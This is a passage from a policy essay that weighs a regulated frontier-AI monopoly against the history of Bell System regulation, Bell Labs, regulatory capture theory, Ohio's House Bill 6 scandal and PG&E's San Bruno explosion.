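2. The firm therefore adds capital until it can't. Let M(K) be the most profit that an unregulated monopolist could make with capital K. M rises, reaches a peak and then falls, because the firm must lower its prices to sell more. The regulated firm stops where M(K) = (s − r)K.
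3. If the regulation has any effect, M is above (s − r)K at its peak. The two can then meet only beyond the peak, where M is falling. An extra dollar of capital at that point brings in less than r, which is what it costs.
4. The firm still hires workers until the last dollar it spends on them brings in exactly a dollar. The last dollar it spends on capital brings in less. It could produce the same amount more cheaply with less capital and more labor.

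Suppose r is 6% and M(K) = 0.08K − 0.00004K², with M and K in millions of dollars. An unregulated monopolist would invest $1 billion, where M peaks at $40 million, and earn 10% on its capital. If the regulator allows a return of 8%, the firm invests until 0.08K − 0.00004K² = 0.02K, which gives K = $1.5 billion and a profit of $30 million. The last dollar of capital then brings in 2 cents a year and costs 6 cents.

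In the model, lowering s towards r makes the waste worse. With an allowed return of 7%, the firm invests $1.75 billion, and the last dollar of capital brings in nothing. At s = r the firm makes no profit whatever it does, so it has no reason to keep costs down. Auditing investments works better. A long gap between reviews also works better, because the firm bears the cost of its own waste for longer, but it encourages the firm to cut inspections.

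Averch and Johnson also predicted that a regulated firm might enter other regulated markets at a loss and drive out competitors. Its assets in the new market would enlarge the rate base, and customers in its original market would make up the loss. Bell's figures for the year to August 1964 fit this pattern. Ordinary long-distance calls and wide-area service, which had no competition and made up 85% of Bell's interstate business, earned 10% or more. Services with competitors tended to earn the least. Telpak, a bulk discount on private lines, earned 0.3%. The FCC thought the gap serious enough to investigate. The gap doesn't prove that Bell was trying to eliminate rivals, because the services shared wires and buildings, and any division of the shared costs is partly arbitrary.

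### How well the theory has held up

For decades, tests of the theory gave weak or mixed results. Plants differ in many ways besides how regulators set their prices, which made fair comparisons hard to find. In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) used about forty years of price reviews for American electricity and gas companies. They found that a company's capital grew by 3% to 4% when the gap between its allowed return on shareholders' money and the estimated cost of that money widened by one percentage point.

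This finding supports the general idea that companies own more of whatever earns them a premium. It doesn't fit the 1962 model exactly, because in that model a higher allowed return leads to less capital. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that overly generous returns cost consumers about $7 billion a year, most of it excess return on capital the companies would have owned anyway.

Cicala gives a different explanation for wasteful spending, and it matters more for safety. On this account, regulation failed where the regulator couldn't check what companies told it. After deregulation, power plants paid 12% less for coal but no less for natural gas. Gas has public market prices, so a regulator can easily tell when a company has overpaid. Companies buy coal under confidential contracts and can attribute a high price to the plant's location or type of boiler.

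The coal result has since come into doubt. Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed it in a comment, also titled *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, using methods that give less weight to unusual plants. The estimated effect fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Many of the unusual plants belonged to a single company that had renegotiated its coal contracts before anyone discussed deregulation. The comment concerns fuel purchases and does not address the scrubber finding.

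### What the FCC could see

AT&T owned both the Bell telephone companies and Western Electric, which sold them most of their equipment. These sales were Bell's equivalent of the confidential coal contract. Suppose Western made a switch for $80 million, including a fair profit, and charged a Bell company $100 million. AT&T would gain an extra $20 million at once. The Bell company would also add $100 million to its rate base instead of $80 million. At an allowed return of 8%, its customers would pay an extra $1.6 million in the first year, plus higher depreciation. Bell maintained that Western was the cheapest supplier available. To check this, the FCC needed Western's costs or a comparable price from an independent manufacturer, but Bell bought too little from outsiders for their prices to be a good guide.

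Congress ordered an investigation of the telephone industry in 1935, and the FCC reported on it in 1939. According to Johnson's dissent, nothing similar followed until 1965. The FCC instead relied on informal talks with the company, which it called "continuing surveillance". Even in 1969, FCC staff, outside consultants and Bell's own officials all took part in a review of Bell's earnings that led to price cuts, according to the FCC's announcement of the cuts.

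The formal inquiry that opened in October 1965 covered Bell's investment, expenses and allowed return, the prices of individual services, and Western Electric's prices and profits. AT&T's chairman, Frederick Kappel, called it "unwarranted and unnecessary", according to an EBSCO reference article. By early 1967 the FCC had held 71 days of hearings, heard 66 witnesses and collected more than 10,000 pages of testimony. It used this evidence to set an allowed return and to divide costs between interstate and local service, but left Western's prices for later.

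In December 1971 the FCC dismissed what remained of the inquiry for lack of staff. Commissioner Robert Bartley, who voted with the majority, called this an admission that the agency lacked the minimum capabilities for its basic duties. Bell had taken in over $17 billion the year before, and most of an ordinary telephone bill paid for expenses the FCC had not examined. As an example of what a closer look might find, Johnson said that when a new tenant moved into an apartment, Bell treated the cost of turning on the telephone as a capital investment, so customers paid a return on it for years.

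Budgets explain only part of the failure. Johnson pointed out that the commissioners had never given Congress a serious estimate of the inquiry's cost, and wrote that "we have no one to blame but ourselves." H. Rex Lee, who also dissented, noted that Congress had just granted all the money the White House budget office had let the FCC request. The FCC later revived the inquiry and decided it in 1977, 14 years after questioning Western's prices in an earlier case. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, also criticized the FCC for concentrating on the percentage return and paying little attention to investment costs and expenses.

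How much the FCC learned about Bell depended at least as much on the size of its staff and its willingness to demand answers as on the number of companies it regulated. Supporters of a single AI developer expect a regulator to see more when it has only one company to watch, but the FCC had one dominant company for thirty years and still didn't examine its costs closely. It held no full inquiry between the 1930s and 1965, when Bell had far fewer rivals than it did later. Competition did make the FCC's job harder. In 1971 the agency blamed its workload partly on new competitors, whose applications took up staff time.

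### "Harm to the network"

Bell also decided what its customers could attach to their telephones. Its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, banned any device the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T defended the ban on grounds of safety and reliability. It said it was responsible for the whole network and so had to control every part of it.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear a conversation. Its maker sold more than 125,000 between 1921 and December 1948, when it complained to the FCC that Bell was telling customers and dealers not to use the device. The FCC held hearings in 1950, heard final arguments in November 1951, and then took more than four years to decide for Bell. It accepted that the cup did no physical damage to the network, but found that it could make the speaker's voice quieter and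 less clear, and counted this as harm to the telephone system.

In *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the FCC's decision. The judges noted that a caller could muffle the sound just as much by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that only the two people on the line would notice. They said customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The court also thought the procedure unfair, because Bell could sell its own devices until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

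Bell rewrote its tariff in 1957 but still banned devices that connected its lines to other systems. One of these was the Carterfone, a cradle that held a telephone handset and passed the sound to and from a two-way radio, so that a caller could talk to someone in a truck or on an oil rig. Thomas Carter's company made about 4,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. Bell threatened Carterfone users with the penalties in its tariff, including loss of service.

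AT&T argued that outside equipment would divide responsibility for keeping the network working, and that its makers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC rejected both arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). It found that the Carterfone did no harm and that the ban on outside equipment had been unlawful from the beginning, because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. Telephone companies could still bar equipment that caused actual harm, and could publish technical standards for the rest. The FCC saw no more need for one supplier of connecting equipment than for one supplier of all the parts of a space probe.

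The telephone companies asked for a delay and warned of a "broad and incalculable adverse effect" on service, according to a later FCC order. AT&T then filed new tariffs that let customers attach their own equipment, but only through a protective device that the telephone company supplied and charged for. Customers still couldn't use their own equipment to send dialing signals into the network. Critics objected that these restrictions, like the ban on the Carterfone, assumed harm without evidence, but the FCC let the tariffs stand.

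Nobody had good independent evidence on how much damage outside equipment did. According to the History of Computer Communications, state regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded in 1973 that it had hurt service, but they had to get their data from AT&T, which hoped to reverse the Carterfone decision. AT&T was the main source of information about the risks, and it would lose sales if they turned out to be small. Some of the risk was real, however. A faulty power supply in a customer's equipment could put a dangerous voltage on a line that a repair worker was handling, and an overly strong signal could spill into other people's calls.

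The FCC's solution was a registration program, adopted in 1975 and fully in effect in 1977 after courts rejected challenges to it. The program set measurable limits on what a device could do to the network, such as the voltage and signal strength it could put on the line. A manufacturer had its product tested against these limits and sent the results to the FCC, which issued a registration number. Customers could then plug the device into a standard jack without AT&T's protective equipment. Bell's own telephones had to meet the same limits.

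Registration kept the protection AT&T said it wanted but removed AT&T as the judge. This is the most useful part of the Bell story for frontier AI on the test of independence. A single AI developer would probably know the most about the dangers of advanced models, and would have a commercial reason to say that other companies' models were too dangerous to allow. A regulator that depended on the developer for evidence would struggle to tell a sincere warning from a self-interested one.

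The remedy would be harder to copy for frontier AI. Engineers could list the main ways a telephone might damage the network and measure each one at the socket, but nobody has a comparable list of limits for frontier models. The Carterfone decision also put the burden of proof on the company that wanted a ban. California's highest court later read it as requiring actual or probable harm, not just possible harm (Supreme Court of California). That rule makes sense when a mistake means some bad telephone calls, but it would be risky for a technology whose first failure might cause a catastrophe.

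### The breakup

By the early 1970s, companies such as MCI wanted to compete with AT&T in long-distance service as well as equipment, and they needed connections to Bell's local lines to reach their customers. In November 1974, the Justice Department sued AT&T for using its local monopolies to shut out these rivals. Judge Harold Greene, who heard the case, concluded that AT&T had the ability and the incentive to do so, according to later testimony on telephone competition (Rosenblum, in *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*). The government's remedy was to remove the incentive by separating the local companies from the rest of AT&T, so that regulators would no longer have to catch each act of discrimination.

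AT&T and the government agreed on a breakup in January 1982. Greene approved the agreement with changes that August in *United States of America v. Western Electric Company, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982), and the breakup took effect on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and the long-distance network. The local companies became seven independent regional companies.

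On the test of sanction, the Bell case offers some support for a monopoly. The government was able to break up AT&T, the heaviest penalty available short of closing it, even though the country depended on the company for nearly all its telephone calls. But the breakup was the work of the Justice Department and a federal court, which did not have to work with AT&T every day, and it took just over nine years from the filing of the suit. AT&T was also unusually easy to divide, because each local company already had its own territory, staff and customers. The telephones kept working throughout.

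The breakup also provided some of the evidence about Western Electric that the FCC had spent years failing to get. According to Lawrence, in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, Bell's local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western in 1982, when they had the same owner, and 58% in 1986, when they no longer did. Lawrence was policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, which had brought the suit. The fall suggests that common ownership had been a large part of the reason the local companies bought from Western. It doesn't prove that Western had overcharged, since they may have wanted different products or a second supplier.

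The new structure lasted only in part. Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, but many of the companies then merged, and Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) points out that AT&T has in key respects reassembled itself.

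## Bell Labs: research under a monopoly

Defenders of monopoly often cite Bell Labs when critics say that monopolies stagnate. Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, invented the transistor while AT&T had almost no competition. If making AI safe takes years of research that brings in no revenue, it matters whether a protected company would pay for that research.

### Research paid for by telephone bills

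In 1982, before the breakup, Bell Labs had a budget of $2 billion and 25,000 employees, 3,000 of them with doctorates, according to a 1985 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Most employees designed products. About 10% of the budget went to research, meaning projects from which the company foresaw no specific short-term benefit. Most of that research still addressed practical problems, and only part of it was basic science.

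Western Electric paid 57% of Bell Labs' budget, mainly for product design. The local telephone companies paid another 11% for computer systems. The remaining 32% covered research and the engineering of the network as a whole. Most of this share came from the license contract, a fee of up to 2.5% of each local company's revenue. About 30% of the fee went to research, so research cost the local companies at most 0.75% of revenue, or 15 cents on a $20 telephone bill.

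The local companies had little say over how AT&T spent the money and couldn't stop paying. Their customers had no other telephone company. The OTA compared the fee to a tax on telephone calls.

Because this income was steady, a project could run for years without producing anything to sell. Researchers had secure jobs and didn't have to apply for grants. Bell was also involved in so many kinds of work that it could probably use an unexpected discovery somewhere. With few rivals, it could let its scientists publish, and they produced about 2,000 papers a year. Basic research like this was unusual. Of 110 American companies that did research and development in information technology in 1981, only seven did any.

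Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, credit Bell Labs with developing radio astronomy (1932), the transistor and cellular telephone technology (both 1947), information theory (1948), the solar cell (1954), the laser (1957) and the Unix operating system (1969). In 1950 Bell Labs employed four future winners of the Nobel Prize in physics.

Protection from competition doesn't fully explain this record. *What Made Bell Labs Great*, in Invention and Technology, describes Bell Labs' early commitment to basic research as "hit-or-miss", although AT&T already dominated the telephone business. Galambos (2011), in *Theodore N. Vail and the Role of Innovation*, argues that AT&T's long record of innovation seems to defy the usual theories of the firm. He largely credits Vail, an early head of the company, for changing its structure and culture.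 If a legislature gave an AI developer the same steady income, its managers could still spend it on something other than research.

### Free patents in 1956

The 1956 antitrust settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license its existing patents without charge. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, had lobbied against separating the two companies, and a congressional committee later cited this lobbying as one reason the government settled for so little. This matters for the test of sanction because a government that depends on a company's laboratory for its defense may be unwilling to break the company up, and it could easily come to depend on a single AI developer in the same way.

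Jamison (2026), in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, thinks we can't know whether the settlement slowed the development of AI, because history has no control groups. Watzinger and colleagues did construct a control group for the narrower question of how free licensing affected invention.

The settlement freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 that Bell had obtained before the lawsuit began in 1949 with about 70,000 patents from other owners. The matched patents came from the same year and class of technology as Bell's, and other inventors had cited them as often before 1949. Inventors must cite the earlier patents they build on, so the researchers used citations by other companies to measure follow-on invention.

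The two groups received citations at about the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents began receiving more in 1955, when companies could already have known that free licensing was likely. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited the average Bell patent 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the 0.115 expected from the control group. That amounts to about 940 extra citations if the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents.

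About 70% of the increase came from individual inventors and companies that were both small and new to patenting. Their citations of Bell's patents rose by 32%. Citations by everyone else rose by 6%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. As a check, Watzinger and colleagues looked at four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, that already had patent agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the settlement. These companies didn't cite Bell's patents any more than before.

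Almost none of the extra invention was in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also find a lasting increase in innovation only in other industries. They attribute this to Bell's local companies, which kept buying their equipment from Western Electric. A start-up could now use Bell's patents to make a better telephone, but it had almost nobody to sell it to.

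Bell didn't cut back on research after losing the patent income, since telephone customers were still paying for it. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. But Bell shifted its research towards telecommunications, because the settlement kept it out of other industries.

### Invention after the breakup

In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Watzinger and Schnitzer applied a similar method to the 1984 breakup. They counted a technology field as related to telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. This gave them 232 fields, which they compared with 6,144 others from the same branches of technology.

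Patenting in the two sets of fields followed the same trend until AT&T agreed to the breakup in 1982. From then until 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies that had held patents before the breakup, and now had a chance to sell to the local telephone companies, filed 63% of the extra ones.

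After the breakup, Bell and its successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than expected, a drop of 24%. To estimate what Bell would have done without the breakup, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighting them so that the total matched Bell's earlier patenting. IBM makes up almost half of the combined record, and the government dropped its own antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. IBM may have changed its behavior too, so the 24% is a rough estimate. By a similar method, the number of Bell's most heavily cited patents was about 16 a year higher than expected, compared with an earlier average of 42.5 a year.

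Inventions also became more varied after the breakup. Watzinger and Schnitzer divided each field into narrow subfields and counted how many had at least one new patent in a given year. The count rose by 7% relative to the comparison fields, and by 8.9% when Bell's own patents were excluded. They conclude that Bell had been trying too few approaches.

Some of the increase may have come from new technology rather than the breakup. Fiber optics, lasers and better microchips were opening up new possibilities in telecommunications in the early 1980s, and a boom confined to that industry would look just like an effect of the breakup. The OTA reported in 1985 that scientific opportunities of this kind may matter more for innovation than the number or size of firms. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out patents on software and data transmission, the increase was still 16%. They also found that patenting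 in oil technology rose by 15% after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. The technologies of the 1980s can't explain that rise, although two breakups are a small sample.

### The decline of basic research

Patents are a poor measure of basic science, which researchers mostly publish in papers. The officials who negotiated the breakup accepted that it might reduce pure research at Bell Labs, and expected faster progress elsewhere to make up for the loss. The breakup also ended the license contract, so AT&T had to decide each year how much of its own money to spend on research while competing for customers.

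For several years the pessimists seemed to be wrong. Physics Today reported in 1991 that the research division still had about 1,200 scientists, as many as in 1984, and still received about 10% of a budget that had grown to $2.9 billion. Watzinger and Schnitzer count four Nobel Prizes for work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990.

AT&T later cut staff at Bell Labs during a difficult market in the early 1990s, and in 1996 the lab became part of Lucent, an equipment company that AT&T spun off. Physics Today's *Bell Labs research regroups as parent Lucent shrinks* describes a physical sciences team that had 300 to 400 people in the late 1970s and about 60 a few years after 1999. In August 2008, Nature reported that four scientists remained in the fundamental physics department, according to Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008).

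Some observers thought the new Bell Labs was better. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*, written at the end of the 1990s, described a laboratory that had cut back fundamental science and become faster and more businesslike. The revival was brief, however. The Vindicator's *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory* reports that Bell Labs had 1,000 people in long-term research in 1999 and 500 a few years later, after Lucent had sold businesses and laid off staff.

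The breakup probably contributed to the decline, but the long delay makes it hard to say how much. Time's *Like Building Refrigerators* links the cuts to AT&T's failures in new markets such as computers, since the laboratory's funding now depended on AT&T's performance. Other companies may also have been retreating from basic science. The share of basic research articles in physics written by authors from private industry fell from about 10% in 1988 to less than 3% in 2005, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science*. Bell's own cuts must explain some of that fall.

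The patent study covers only the years up to 1990, before most of this happened, so its reassuring result about Bell's best inventions comes from a time when AT&T was still paying for research on the old scale.

### The answering machine

In 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a telephone answering machine. AT&T didn't patent it or put it on sale. Managers kept it secret because they expected customers to make fewer calls if they feared being recorded. Americans couldn't buy an answering machine with magnetic recording until 1953.

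Accounts differ over how much of the delay to blame on AT&T's monopoly. Watzinger and Schnitzer treat it as an example of the economist Kenneth Arrow's replacement effect. A monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer would, because the new product would take sales away from the one it already sells. The historian Mark Clark, whose work is one of their sources for the story, also looked beyond AT&T. In a paper for the Audio Engineering Society, Clark (1993) set out to show how social and economic factors held back magnetic recording in the United States generally. If those factors were strong enough, a competitive telephone industry might have been slow to sell answering machines too.

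AT&T's motive doesn't fit Arrow's idea perfectly either, because the managers were afraid of losing telephone calls, not sales of an older machine. But the monopoly mattered regardless of the motive. In a competitive industry, another company could have tested whether customers really minded, but Bell's ban on outside equipment made that very difficult.

Bell was also slow with ordinary business equipment. Its share of the market for private branch exchanges, the switchboards that route calls inside an office building, fell from 100% to 24% in the eight years after customers could buy them elsewhere. The OTA attributed this partly to high prices and slow development. Western Electric designed equipment to last for decades, which made sense while AT&T owned all of it.

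Regulation caused some of the delay. In December 1976, FCC staff refused to approve a new AT&T computer terminal because it could store and process text and so might count as a computer. The commissioners took nine months to overrule them. Makers of unregulated terminals could release new models without waiting for approval.

### Capability research and safety research

Slow product launches are a drawback in telephone service, but a regulator worried about AI might want them. The Bell evidence suggests that a monopoly would slow capability research somewhat, but perhaps not by much. If the breakup raised invention by 19%, invention under the monopoly was about 16% below the competitive level. In the race model with a limit on speed, by contrast, a lone lab took almost four times as long as three racing labs. The comparison is loose, because patents don't measure speed and AT&T had no reason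 to fear that its inventions would cause a catastrophe. Still, Bell invented the transistor while it had a monopoly, so a regulator that wanted slow progress would be unwise to rely on a monopoly to produce it.

Much of the benefit of safety research goes to people other than the company that pays for it, as with basic science. On this point Bell's history is evidence for a monopoly, since a guaranteed income supported basic research there for decades and competition eventually eroded that research. But the money came from a fee, and a government could charge several competing labs a similar one. At 0.75% of revenue, a lab that took in $20 billion a year would contribute $150 million to safety research.

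Bell, however, seems to have explored a narrower range of inventions than a competitive industry did, even though it had the best industrial laboratory in the country. That counts against a monopoly over frontier AI, because nobody yet knows which methods will keep very capable models under control, and it helps to have many groups trying different ones.

A single developer might also keep its safety findings to itself. Bell usually published its research, but it hid the answering machine when managers thought it would hurt the business. An AI developer that found a serious flaw in its own model would have a stronger motive to stay quiet, and there would be no rival lab to find the same flaw independently. This makes a monopoly do worse on the test of visibility, because a regulator learns a good deal from what other experts publish. Secrecy also hurts outside researchers. Louis Lanzerotti,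 a physicist who had worked at Bell Labs, said in Physics Today's *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* that when companies publish less, other physicists don't know which problems are important.

A government could order the developer to share its safety research, much as the US ordered AT&T to license its patents. But the 1956 settlement that required this licensing helped outsiders only in industries where they could sell what they made. If one project owned every frontier model, outside researchers could read about its safety methods but would have no comparable model to test them on unless they were also given access to the project's models.

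The order would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which was unnecessary in the 1956 settlement. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought the antitrust suit against Bell had allowed the commercial semiconductor industry to start. That was good for electronics, but a regulator trying to slow AI would not want its disclosure rules to create new competitors.

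## Electricity and gas utilities: captured regulators and the PG&E disasters

Electricity and gas companies are a closer comparison to frontier AI than the Bell System was, because their mistakes can kill people. Most local suppliers have been regulated monopolies for the past century, under a state commission that approves their prices and inspects their equipment. Their record is mainly relevant to the tests of independence and sanction.

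### Why an industry outbids its customers

Suppose a commission's decision would bring a utility an extra $50 million a year, paid for by 5 million customers. The company can sensibly spend millions on lawyers, expert witnesses and political donations to get that decision. Each customer would lose $10 a year, which is less than the cost of taking a morning off work to attend the hearing, and most would never know the hearing took place.

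*The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler, built a general theory on this imbalance. Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Voters choose between whole packages of policies every few years, so an individual gains almost nothing by studying any single policy. Politicians need votes and money, and an organized industry can supply both. Limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year at the time, and Stigler thought an informed public would have voted them down. But a politician who turned down ten large industries would face well-funded campaigns by all of them to replace him.

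Stigler expected most industries to ask for protection from new competitors before they asked for cash. Existing oil refiners, for example, would have to share a government subsidy with the new refiners it attracted, but they would keep the whole gain if the government kept newcomers out. By 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. A regulated monopoly starts with this protection and then has to keep it.

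Stigler's own evidence was suggestive but thin. He looked at the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were too long for trucks to compete, and where the roads were good. These factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler also tried to predict when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, but more than half of his estimates were too weak to mean much.

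In this account the industry simply wins. The economist Sam Peltzman published a more general version in 1976, in which a regulator balances the industry's support against that of its customers. A made-up example shows how this works. A utility supplies electricity at a cost of 10 cents a unit, and at a price of p cents its profit in millions of dollars is (p − 10)(30 − p). Left alone, it would charge 20 cents and make $100 million. Let each $1 million of profit bring the regulator one unit of political support, and let each cent on the price cost w units. The regulator's total support is

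(p − 10)(30 − p) − wp,

which is highest at p = 20 − w/2. If customers hardly notice their bills and w is 2, the regulator sets a price of 19 cents, almost the monopoly price. If they are angry and w is 16, the price is 12 cents and the profit falls to $36 million. Even a regulator who cares a lot about the company stops short of 20 cents, because a small cut from the monopoly price costs the company very little and still pleases customers.

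In Peltzman's version of the theory, capture is a matter of degree and is worst where the public isn't paying attention. Customers see their electricity bill every month but not the condition of a gas pipe under the street, so a regulator who lets a company postpone inspections loses no support until the pipe explodes. This suggests that a commission might do reasonably well on prices and badly on safety.

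### A famous result and its coding error

Stigler had come to the subject by studying electricity prices. In 1962 he and Claire Friedland published one of the first statistical tests of whether regulation had any effect. About a third of the states did not yet regulate electricity in 1920, so they could compare prices in regulated and unregulated states in the early 1920s. After they adjusted for income, urbanization, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power, prices in the regulated states were less than 5% lower, and the difference was statistically weak. Economists had assumed that regulation kept prices well below the monopoly level, and the finding persuaded many of them to start testing that assumption.

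The 5% figure was wrong. Peltzman explained why in Chicago Booth Review (1993), after repeating the calculation with Friedland's original data. Studies like this normally code regulated states as 1 and unregulated states as 0, but Stigler and Friedland had used 10 instead of 1, which made the estimated effect ten times too small. They had also used common logarithms instead of natural ones, which shrank it by a further factor of 2.3. With both mistakes corrected, regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half.

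The corrected effect was still not statistically significant, so the study that led a generation of economists to doubt regulation is poor evidence for either side. Some of the later work that replaced it supports Stigler's view of regulators. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, used data over time instead of comparing states, and concluded that regulators were more likely to respond to companies' concerns than to customers'. Regulators tended to act when falling prices were cutting into profits.

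### How to prove capture

Some political scientists and historians think the idea of regulatory capture has become too popular. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture after almost any regulatory failure, often on the basis of a good story. One example is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older the commission got, the more it would see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the commission was captured, but it shows only what Olney expected.

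Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard for claims of capture. The accuser should say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could contradict, and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. A company that benefits from a rule hasn't necessarily captured its regulator. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider perhaps the best-documented American example, may not fully meet this standard.

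They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a new agency, from weak capture, where the industry's influence makes regulation worse but regulation still does some good. They expect weak capture to be common. If they are right, the risk of capture isn't a sufficient reason to reject a regulated AI monopoly, since a weakly captured regulator might still prevent some disasters. The risk does make the monopoly less attractive than it looks to supporters who assume a perfectly loyal regulator.

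The requirement to show intent is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. It also leaves out inspectors who trust a company out of habit or have no time to check what it says, who can do as much damage as those who take bribes.

### House Bill 6 in Ohio

In a recent Ohio case, prosecutors did try to prove intent. FirstEnergy, an electricity company based in Akron, was affiliated with two aging nuclear plants that were losing money. In 2019 the state legislature passed House Bill 6, which included a $1 billion bailout for the plants (Law360's *Ex-FirstEnergy Execs Face New Bribery Charges After Mistrial* puts it at $1.3 billion).

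FirstEnergy's money had helped pass the law. Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, ran a $60 million scheme that elected his allies, won him power in the legislature and got the bill passed. He then used what WTOP's *Jury can’t reach verdict in corruption trial of 2 ex-FirstEnergy executives* (2026) calls a dirty-tricks campaign to stop citizens from overturning it in a referendum. The bailout was worth $1 billion, almost 17 times the cost of the scheme.

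FirstEnergy also paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before the governor appointed him to chair the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, which regulated the company. Prosecutors say that Chuck Jones, then FirstEnergy's chief executive, and Michael Dowling, its top lobbyist, arranged the payment as a bribe. In return, they say, Randazzo helped draft and promote House Bill 6 and did the company other favors as chairman. Signal Ohio (2026) reports that, according to the state's case, the two men dined with the incoming governor on December 18, 2018, then drove to Randazzo's home.

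The defense instead portrayed Randazzo as "a thief" and "a con man", according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Can’t Reach Verdict in Corruption Trial of Fired FirstEnergy Execs* (2026). Jon Husted, who was lieutenant governor when Randazzo got the job, testified that Jones and Dowling were still pushing for someone else at the time of the payment. The jury also had to decide whether a man who had not yet taken office counted as a public official. After six weeks of trial and nine days of deliberation, it could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in March 2026.

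A grand jury indicted both men again in June, on charges including bribery and conspiracy, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). The Ohio attorney general accused them of trying "to control the regulator that influenced the company's stock prices". WYSU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026) lists 14 counts of tampering with records against Dowling alone. Householder is serving 20 years in prison, and one of his associates received a five-year sentence. Randazzo died while facing state and federal charges. FirstEnergy reached an agreement with federal prosecutors in 2021 and paid a $230 million penalty. Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidy the same year.

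By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case against the legislature is much stronger than the case against the commission. Householder's conviction establishes that FirstEnergy's money bought a law, but the jury was divided on whether it also bought the commission's chairman. Ohio also isn't a pure example of capture by a monopoly. The plants sold their power in a competitive market and needed rescuing from cheaper rivals, which shows that companies with competitors seek favors too.

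The case is still a warning about regulators' independence. Utilities had a billion-dollar interest in who ran a state agency, and few voters could have named its chairman. Federal investigators and prosecutors, rather than the commission, exposed the scheme. Similarly, the Justice Department and a court dealt with AT&T when the FCC had not.

### The San Bruno explosion

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) is a clearer test of a supervised monopoly. It supplies gas and electricity to most of northern and central California, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has overseen it for more than a century.

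On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline 30 inches across burst in a residential part of San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion threw a 28-foot, 3,000-pound section of the pipe about 100 feet. The gas caught fire, killing eight people, destroying 38 homes and damaging another 70, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents.

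PG&E had installed the defective pipe in 1956. On the day of the accident, poorly planned electrical work at a terminal in Milpitas raised the pressure in the line. The NTSB also blamed PG&E's program for checking old pipes, which should have found the bad section and had it repaired or removed. In both this accident and a 1981 leak from a PG&E gas line in San Francisco, the company had inaccurate records, sent workers who couldn't close the valves, and took too long to shut off the gas. The NTSB called these repeated failures evidence of a systemic problem in its *Pipeline Accident Report*.

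The CPUC had regulated PG&E throughout the 29 years between the two accidents and failed to detect how poor the checking program was. It had also made the problem worse. PublicCEO reports that the CPUC in 1961 and federal regulators in 1970 required pressure tests only for new pipelines and exempted those already in the ground. These tests, in which engineers fill a pipe to well above its normal pressure to see whether it holds, would probably have revealed the defects. Although the area's only gas company was fully subject to the rules, its most dangerous pipes were exempt from the tests.

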